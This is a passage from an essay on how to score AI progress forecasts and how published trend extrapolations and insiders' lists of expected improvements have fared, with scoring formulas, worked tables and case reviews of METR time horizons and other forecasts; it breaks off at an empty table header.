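The insiders gave the gains as 80% ranges. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends scoring such ranges with the interval score, which penalises both wide ranges and misses. For an 80% range, the penalty is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The panel's range for A was 0.4 to 1.8 doublings, and the result of 0.6 falls inside, so the penalty is 1.4. A more confident panel that gave 0.8 to 1.2 would have received a penalty of 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.4.

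The three fixes that worked produced 1.5 doublings, not far below the 1.86 the forecaster had expected from the whole list. The other 2.1 doublings came from improvements that weren't on the list. The uncorrected total was too low because the list was incomplete, and more accurate entries would hardly have helped. A list could also have an accurate total despite inaccurate entries, if the shortfall from failed fixes happened to offset the gains from improvements nobody foresaw.

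### Scoring the totals

The logarithmic score, which dates from 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an outcome x, it is

log score = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

Higher scores are better. The score falls with the square of the error, and a forecast that gave the outcome no chance scores minus infinity, which rules out single-number forecasts.

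The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is more forgiving. It takes every possible threshold, works out the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at or below this?", and adds the results up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(u) − 1{u ≥ x})² du

F(u) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below u, and the second term is 1 for thresholds at or above the actual outcome and 0 for those below it. For a normal forecast, with z = (x − μ)/σ, it comes to

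CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of z. Lower is better, and the unit is the same as the outcome's, in this case doublings. For a single number the CRPS is simply the size of the miss, so a forecaster can compare a bare trend line with a list that has an error band.

### The trend as the baseline

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the question was. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecast with a simple reference, usually the historical record for that place and time of year. The skill score is

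skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_best − S_ref)

where S is the forecast's average score, S_ref the reference's and S_best a perfect forecast's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that merely equals the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. For the Brier score and the CRPS, S_best is 0 and the formula becomes 1 − S/S_ref. For log scores the plain difference is easier to use, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a study of weather forecasts.

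The right reference for a catalogue is a plain trend. Anyone can calculate one on the day the insiders write their list, with little effort and without knowing what is on it, so the skill score measures what the inside knowledge added. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, such as Moore's law for computer chips, but cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. An insider might see these events coming.

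Every forecast in the invented example has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, so the scores differ only because the central predictions differ. The last row adds the list's 1.86 doublings to the trend's 3.

| Forecast | Doublings | Hours | Log score | CRPS | Skill against the trend (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 3.0 | 64 | −1.02 | 0.383 | 0 |
| List, uncorrected | 1.86 | 29 | −3.18 | 1.340 | −2.5 |
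| List, corrected | 3.1 | 69 | −0.93 | 0.329 | 0.14 |
| List added to trend | 4.86 | 232 | −1.85 | 0.810 | −1.1 |

The uncorrected list assigned the actual outcome about a ninth of the probability density that the trend did. Adding the list's expected gains to the trend overshot, because the trend already includes past gains from similar fixes. The corrected list scored slightly better than the trend.

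The uncorrected list would have looked good against an easier reference. Its skill is 0.58 against a forecast of no progress with the same error band, and it also beats a trend with a 7-month doubling time, which scores −3.60. Whoever runs the comparison therefore has to choose the starting year of the baseline trend in advance.

The scoring rule also needs to be chosen in advance, because proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. If the trend forecast had a standard deviation of only 0.3, its log score would have been −2.02, worse than that of the forecast that added the list to the trend. But its CRPS would have been better, at 0.48. The rankings would differ because the log score heavily penalizes overconfidence, while the CRPS rewards being close to the outcome.

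Skill scores should not decide who gets a prize, though. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Dividing by the reference forecast's score makes errors count for more when the reference was accurate, so forecasters gain by shifting their forecasts towards the outcome the reference rated more likely. With a baseline of 70% on a single question, someone who believes the probability is 90% maximises their expected Brier skill by reporting 98%. The advantage fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. A simple precaution is to award prizes on the raw score and calculate skill afterwards.

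### Why one year is not enough

The corrected list beat the trend, but this means very little because their forecasts were only five hours apart, at 69 and 64 hours. The list would have won with any outcome above 66 hours and lost with any below it, so the result was close to chance. METR (2026) also describes the error bars on its time horizons as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

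A short calculation shows how much evidence it takes to separate two methods. Suppose one of them is exactly right and the other's central prediction is off by g doublings, both with standard deviation σ. The right one wins by g²/(2σ²) in log score on average, but the margin varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of g/σ. For the average margin to reach twice its standard error, the number of independent forecasts has to be about

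n = 16 × (σ/g)²

About eight forecasts are enough to distinguish the trend from the uncorrected list, because their predictions differ by 1.14 doublings. The trend and the corrected list differ by only a tenth of a doubling, so distinguishing them takes about a thousand forecasts. Nobody will ever collect that many, but a forecaster hardly needs to choose between two methods that agree so closely.

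Using eight benchmarks in one year gives fewer than eight independent results, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 configurations of leading models, each a model at one effort setting, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, together they carry as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. By that formula, the twelve benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

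Zhu's correlations somewhat overstate the problem because they are between the scores of different models, whereas a comparison of methods depends on the correlation between forecast errors. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which a trend forecast would already predict. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%, so much of the overlap remained. Even if the correlation between forecast errors were 0.5, twelve benchmarks would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

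Picking dissimilar benchmarks may add a little independent evidence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, but a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04. Some of the correlations in that analysis are based on as few as five models. Lists from several companies in the same year would overlap too, since a new training method can spread through the industry in months. Most of the independent evidence therefore has to come from different years.

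Scores from a run of ordinary years can also mislead. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then people who said 2% have a slightly worse record than those who said zero. Likewise, a list-based forecast that correctly includes a small chance of a sudden jump will usually score a little worse than a trend forecast that leaves it out.

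### How scoring goes wrong

Many predictions are too vague to score. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, judged this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. A commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural way to count code. In 2024, someone predicted that within a year people would mostly stop using Adam, a standard algorithm for training models. jessicata graded this "partially correct" because a rival algorithm had become popular. A prediction that specified a level of ability, a memory limit, a speed and a deadline was easier to grade. A model with a similar score arrived one quarter late.

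Precise questions take a lot of work to write, so Sempere suggests a partial solution, which is to ask several overlapping questions about the same fuzzy idea. For an entry such as "better environments", an organiser could ask how many faulty graders the company had repaired, how many long tasks it had added, and whether results had improved in a specified comparison run.

Even a precise entry can be hard to score if nobody can tell how much of the gain came from that fix. Costa (2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Those seven form a fairly smooth line, but readers cannot use it to separate the effects of compute, algorithms, data and testing methods.

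A company can measure a fix's effect better by training models with and without it, but the gains from different fixes can still overlap. Suppose that repairing the graders (A) adds 0.8 doublings alone, the first long tasks (B1) add 0.7 alone, and both together add 1.1. The repairs then add 0.8 if they are made first and 0.4 if they are made second. The results table above uses the average of the two orders, 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B1, so that the gains add up to 1.1. Somebody has to choose such a rule before the results come in, or the insiders behind each fix will argue for the order that favours them.

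Predictions collected after the fact are a biased sample. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress. Selection can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are, because when many people make many forecasts, some will be right by luck. Sempere quotes a review of past futurists in which poor predictors often used a few successes to promote their next predictions. An old list that turned out well is weak evidence unless we know how many other lists there were.

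The test itself can change during the year. A survey at the end of 2024 asked 421 people to forecast several AI benchmarks and other measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's analysis of the answers describes several problems:

- OSWorld, a test of using a computer, changed most of its tasks in July.
- The starting score for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, came from OpenAI, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose results are often lower.
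- The final score on RE-Bench covered only five of its seven tasks.
- OpenAI dropped one of the risk categories in the survey, so nobody could settle that question.

Switching to new versions of METR's tasks could easily determine which forecast wins the invented contest. Costa compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on its January 2026 collection. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, 3 doublings on the old tasks would be 3.6 on the new ones, and the extra 0.6 is nearly as large as the trend forecast's error. A change in the statistical analysis can matter as much. METR reported in March 2026 that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower them by up to 35%. If the final figure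 fell from 100 hours to 65 and the starting figure stayed the same, the trend forecast would score better than the corrected list.

Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to fix from outside. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing but cannot check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders would face the same limits with the results of a confidential catalogue.

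### What a fair comparison needs

The organiser of a fair comparison would record five things before the year begins:

1. The full list, with each entry's date, probability and expected gain.
2. The rule that turns the list into a total, including the cut for overlaps and the correction for unlisted improvements. If the forecaster could choose the correction afterwards, dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.6 would have hit 100 hours exactly.
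3. A trend forecast for the same measure, made on the same day, with its starting year and error band.
4. How to determine the outcome, including who will run the test, which models count, and what happens if the test changes.
5. The scoring rule.

The date of a forecast matters even within a few weeks. The survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. The organisers knew when each person had answered, so they could separate forecasts made before the announcement from those made after. It would have been unfair to compare a trend extrapolated in early December with a list written in mid-January.

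When a test changes, the tester can measure a set of older models on both versions to see how the scores shift. Costa recommends choosing these anchor models from across the full range of scores, and estimates that about 31 would be needed to detect a 10% stretch in METR's scale. That is ambitious, since METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available. AI companies could help by keeping old models accessible to testers. It would also help to have a second measure from another organisation, because 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's time-horizon programme.

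A company that wants to keep its list confidential can publish a hash of the file, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing even one character of the list would produce a different hash, so the company can't quietly edit it later. Zhu did this with the leaderboard data for the benchmark study. A company could still publish hashes of twenty different lists and reveal only the best one, so it should also announce how many lists it has hashed and agree to let an outside reviewer score all of them.

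The organiser also has to publish failures. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis and reported that two had failed, one of them because a figure was 14.9 points when the threshold was 15. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* already does something similar with public predictions about AI. It repeats the previous year's exercise of registering forecasts in advance and comparing them with what happened. Adding an insiders' list and a mechanical trend forecast to such a survey would take little extra work.

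AI companies could start with the planning documents they already have, rather than wait eight years for an answer. For each year, a reviewer could take the last research plan each company wrote before the year began, turn it into a catalogue, and score it against a trend fitted only to data from before that year. This would be a backtest, a test on past data that uses only what people knew at the time. The reviewer would have to choose the documents by a fixed rule, so that a company couldn't hand over only its best guesses. Ideally, whoever converts an old plan into numbers would not know which of its fixes had worked.

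## How AI trend extrapolations have turned out

Backtesting company plans requires private company documents, but anyone can check a published extrapolation once its date has passed. Extrapolations that assumed a steady pace have been too low more often than too high. A well-known forecast of accelerating progress was too high through 2025, though its authors now think actual progress has moved ahead of it.

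### METR's March 2025 trend

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They projected that if this trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many tasks that take a person a month within five years.

The best model tested by then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The table projects that horizon forward to the release dates of four later models, assuming it doubles every seven months. The measurements for 2025 come from METR's January 2026 update, which covers both the original tasks and the expanded collection.

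| Model | Released | Projected horizon | Measured, original tasks | Measured, expanded collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 42 min | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 26 min | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 h 5 min | – | about 12 h |

The projection was too low every time, but on the original tasks it was inside METR's 95% interval for all three models from 2025. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. METR wrote in January that growth over 2025 had been consistent with the historical trend. On the expanded collection, the projections for the same three models were below the intervals, so whether the projection counts as accurate for 2025 depends on which tasks the forecaster had agreed to use.

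The evidence from Opus 4.6 was much clearer. Its time horizon was nearly two doublings above the projection, and even the bottom of its very wide interval was 5.3 hours. Cotra adds that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

Some estimates had already suggested a faster pace. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year so far. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 alone. Extrapolating at that rate would have projected 2 hours 13 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR measured on the original tasks, but still only 5 hours 21 minutes for Opus 4.6.

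The latest measurement is rougher. Kinniment and colleagues published new horizons on 20 November 2026, using a collection with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, five simple extrapolations would have done as follows:

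| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 7 months (since 2019) | 8 hours | −2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 143 days (2024 only) | 22 hours | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5 h 20 min | 196 days (since 2019) | 19 hours | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5 h 20 min | 131 days (since 2023) | 36 hours | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5 h 20 min | 89 days (since 2024) | 89 hours | +1.1 |

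The last three rows use the doubling times that METR published in January 2026. The middle doubling time would have given a nearly perfect forecast, but a forecaster had no obvious way of knowing that in January. The outcome is also too imprecise for a difference of a few tenths of a doubling to be meaningful, because METR mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long the new tasks take humans.

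Cotra's revised forecast is an example of overcorrection. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra replaced the January median of 24 hours with a guess of more than 100, partly because AI agents had carried out some very large, precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. The November estimate of 40 hours, if about right, matches Cotra's original 80th percentile and is well below the revised guess. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in November is only 1.7 doublings in nine and a half months, which is slower than the trend. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder than earlier tasks of the same length.

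### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data from 38 language models before making a forecast. For the forecast itself, they extended the trend in the best models' ratings on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, then converted the projected rating into a benchmark score.

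"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted scores on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects. It predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would fix 87% of the bugs and agents with simple, general-purpose scaffolding would fix 54%. The best published score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored about 74% with a deliberately minimal scaffold.

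The forecast was six points too high for the best agents and about twenty points too low for simple ones. It implied that elaborate scaffolding would still add 33 points, but the real difference was about seven. Models had learned to do much of the scaffolding's work themselves. The backtest could hardly have revealed this, because the relationship between rating and score in past models can change when developers start training models to work as agents.

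The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 overestimated progress on the same benchmark. A commenter in a discussion started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out.

Another commenter examined the scenario's time-horizon curve, on which each doubling comes sooner than the last. The curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's in August was 25 minutes. METR later measured a 50% horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5. Since 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was probably about an hour, two doublings below the curve.

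### The jump at Claude Mythos

Anthropic's capabilities index rose in a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scores about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic measured the change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend, and the result depended on where it put the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The later bend leaves hardly any data for the steeper line, so one unusually good model can greatly increase its slope.

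Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify, and said it did not know whether the new trend would continue. Nine days later it announced Opus 4.7, whose score fell on the old trend line. This was not a clean test of whether the new trend would continue, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos belong to different model families.

The jump could have been a one-off step or the start of a steeper slope. After a step, the index would go back to gaining about 15.5 points a year, but from a higher level. On a steeper slope, it would gain nearly 29 points a year. A discovery by human researchers might well produce a step, while AI that speeds up research should produce a lasting change in slope.

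### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The best evidence for a change in slope comes from METR's November 2026 assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

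METR estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the following year's gain.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there had been a single step at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased internal models do not fit that account. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card.

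The data could still reflect both a one-time jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay's best guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. These are one forum user's fits to a handful of points, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

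METR's own estimate also varied with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant for forecasting the best model from any company.

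METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as an explanation, and one described a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted, as "My favored interpretation". METR also reported that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

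Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
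3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which fits Cotra's calculation. But the company estimated in April that doubling the pace would take about ten times the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, so twelvefold would not be nearly enough. Such self-reports have also been too high before, so the match is only weak support for METR's 80%.

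The evidence that METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

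METR's published figures are good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence of how much. The cause of the speedup is least certain, because identifying it depends most on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. If so, a forecaster outside the company would have learned of it almost four months late.

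### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts with a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared the model's August predictions with METR's findings. They took METR's report to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Daniel Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the group, but even with his settings, the model's probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%.

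Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, like the group, had expected less, forecasting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks before METR's report.

Lifland and colleagues then revised their forecasts sharply, focusing on when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have its AI systems and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

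They reached the new dates by several routes:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reported for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff reported | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

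The last prediction moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May, because growth from May to November is then slower than in a typical run that matches only the November figure. The predicted dates therefore depend on when the acceleration began as well as on its size.

Most of the methods start from the same few observations at one company, so they are less independent than they look. The group says METR's report was the biggest single influence on its revision. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration closer to 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its share would be about 1.2 times, which is roughly what forecasters had expected. The August model may have been badly wrong, or a noisy estimate may have come out high and led the group to overcorrect. In November the group was still unsure why its model had missed, and it called its analysis of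 the question highly preliminary.

### How often extrapolations were low or high

Of ten forecasts, five were too low, four were too high and one was about right. Three of the five time-horizon extrapolations to November 2026 were too low, one was too high and one was about right. On SWE-bench Verified, one forecast was too low and two were too high. The *AI 2027* curve for the 80% time horizon was too high, and the old trend line on Anthropic's index was too low.

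These ten tests are far from independent, because the same few model releases determined most of the results. Still, the errors follow a pattern. Every time-horizon forecast based on the long-run rate was too low. The forecasts that were too high include the one with the shortest window and both from *AI 2027*, which assumed that progress would speed up early and fast.

The errors were also about as large as a sensible error band would have implied. In the invented example, the standard deviation was one doubling for a one-year forecast. The January 2026 extrapolations were off by 0.2 to 1.1 doublings after nearly a year. The seven-month trend from March 2025 was off by 2.3 doublings after 21 months, about one and a half times the example's standard deviation for two years. If a forecaster had published that trend with a similar error band, the central estimate would have been wrong, but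 the outcome would not have been very surprising.

### Benchmarks and real work

All these comparisons test whether a trend in test results continued. Naam instead used company data to make a comparison with real work. According to Faisal, Naam's figures put the horizon at an 80% success rate, on tasks from inside the company, at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment. The horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours.

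Naam also gives much larger ratios, based on an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. But the estimate was extrapolated from index scores rather than measured by METR. A 50% horizon of about 40 hours, as in November, would normally go with an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. The smaller ratios, though still very large, are therefore the fairer comparison.

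METR answers that its trend concerns well-specified tasks, which it has never presented as typical of real work. It describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, which often involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a gap of 33 or 41 times fits that expectation.

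Part of the gap may also come from whose working time is measured. METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI timed its tasks by how long they take its own staff, that difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. If more than a fifth of the short tasks that staff give a model cannot be done, no model could reach 80% on them.

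These answers explain why the horizons differ in level, but not why they would grow at different rates. If real work were a fixed number of times harder, its horizon would double as often as METR's. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give a better model messier work, which would hold the measured horizon down. But if the difference lasts, a forecaster could predict METR's horizon correctly and still greatly overestimate how useful AI will be in a year.

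METR has begun to measure some of this messier work directly. In one task, models design new AI evaluations. Faisal reports that METR's staff rated every model from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", though they would not have used any of Opus 5.5's designs. There are too few such tasks so far to fit a trend.

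## How insiders' and experts' AI forecasts have turned out

Insiders' lists of pending improvements are harder to check than old trend lines because few people have published such lists in advance. The best-known public attempt is from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

### Aschenbrenner's list of improvements

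Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, divided progress into growth in training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and "unhobbling". By unhobbling he meant simple changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. For compute and algorithms he extended trends, adding about half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) a year for each. His expectations for unhobbling were closer to a catalogue. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, they included:

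- giving models more time to reason before they answer
- letting them use a computer as people do
- "onboarding" them like new employees, by having them read a particular set of documents.

Longer reasoning arrived within months, when OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Of the items on the list, its value is the easiest to estimate from outside. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index, which rose by about that much in a typical year before Claude Mythos. Teaching the model to reason was therefore worth roughly a year of progress, though some of the gap may come from other improvements OpenAI made in the same months. Progress sped up in 2024, so anyone who read the list that June and forecast faster progress than the long-run trend would have been right.

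Computer use took longer. Epoch AI found that the best score on OSWorld, a set of 361 simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% a year later. Most of the tasks changed in between, so the exact gain is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that agents acting as personal assistants struggled to get widespread use in 2025. Programmers adopted agents much faster, and in February 2026 evjang (2026) described coding agents that can use a computer as "automated scientists", able to run a series of experiments or write a web browser from scratch.

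The forecast about onboarding has turned out worst. In January 2026 the engineer ezyang (2026) explained that for each new project, somebody has to write down the background a model needs, and that the model may have to talk to people to get some of it. A human developer picks this up gradually by reading code, asking colleagues and finishing projects. A model could do the same only with continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning on the job.

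Others have graded the essay as a whole. In March, Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) rated tool use as on track but found no "drop-in coworker" yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged mid-year that the prediction about AI researchers was still open. Both relied heavily on Claude for the analysis, so they are more useful as collections of public evidence than as expert verdicts. Both also marked Aschenbrenner down for expecting AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but that grade was out of date by July, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that figure.

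Two of the three improvements arrived within about two years, and the third has arrived only in part. Aschenbrenner's chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* forecast that effective compute would grow by three to six orders of magnitude by 2027, with further gains from unhobbling. But he gave no probabilities for the three improvements and no expected benchmark gains, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether the improvements helped as much as he expected.

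### An eight-hour horizon by August 2025

In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in the coming months, because companies were about to greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get their largest training runs to work well. If this succeeded, the best 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. Models might also come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified and solve 75–80% of Cybench, a set of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions.

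When GPT-5 came out that August, its measured horizon was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours on METR's original tasks and 1.2 short on the expanded collection. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, well short of the maximum. Only the Cybench forecast came true that year, with a score of 82% by the end of December.

The fixes had shipped. According to ryan_greenblatt, companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several serious training runs much bigger than GPT-4, but none of this produced a very large jump. Time horizons grew about 50% faster than they had historically, and even that could have been a single bump when o3 came out. This is the best public evidence against adding an expected improvement on top of a trend. However, it is only one case, and ryan_greenblatt had considered the eight hours plausible, which is weaker than a central forecast.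 A reader also suggested that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case the company could do more than GPT-5 showed.

By the figures in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra's blog, the eight-hour mark fell six months late, with Claude Opus 4.6.

By then ryan_greenblatt had already revised the forecast downwards, lowering the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15% and expecting a doubling time of 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes on the expanded collection, that rate gives about 24 hours on 20 November 2026. METR measured about 40 hours on its new tasks, so the revised forecast, which no longer relied on the list, was 0.7 doublings too low. This was a smaller error than that of the earlier list-based forecast, which was too high.

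### Lists of what models could not do

People who expected slow progress wrote lists as well. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued in March 2025 that no known way of improving models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The argument rested on several limits that Ruthenis expected to persist:

| Expected limit | Evidence by late 2026 |
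|---|---|
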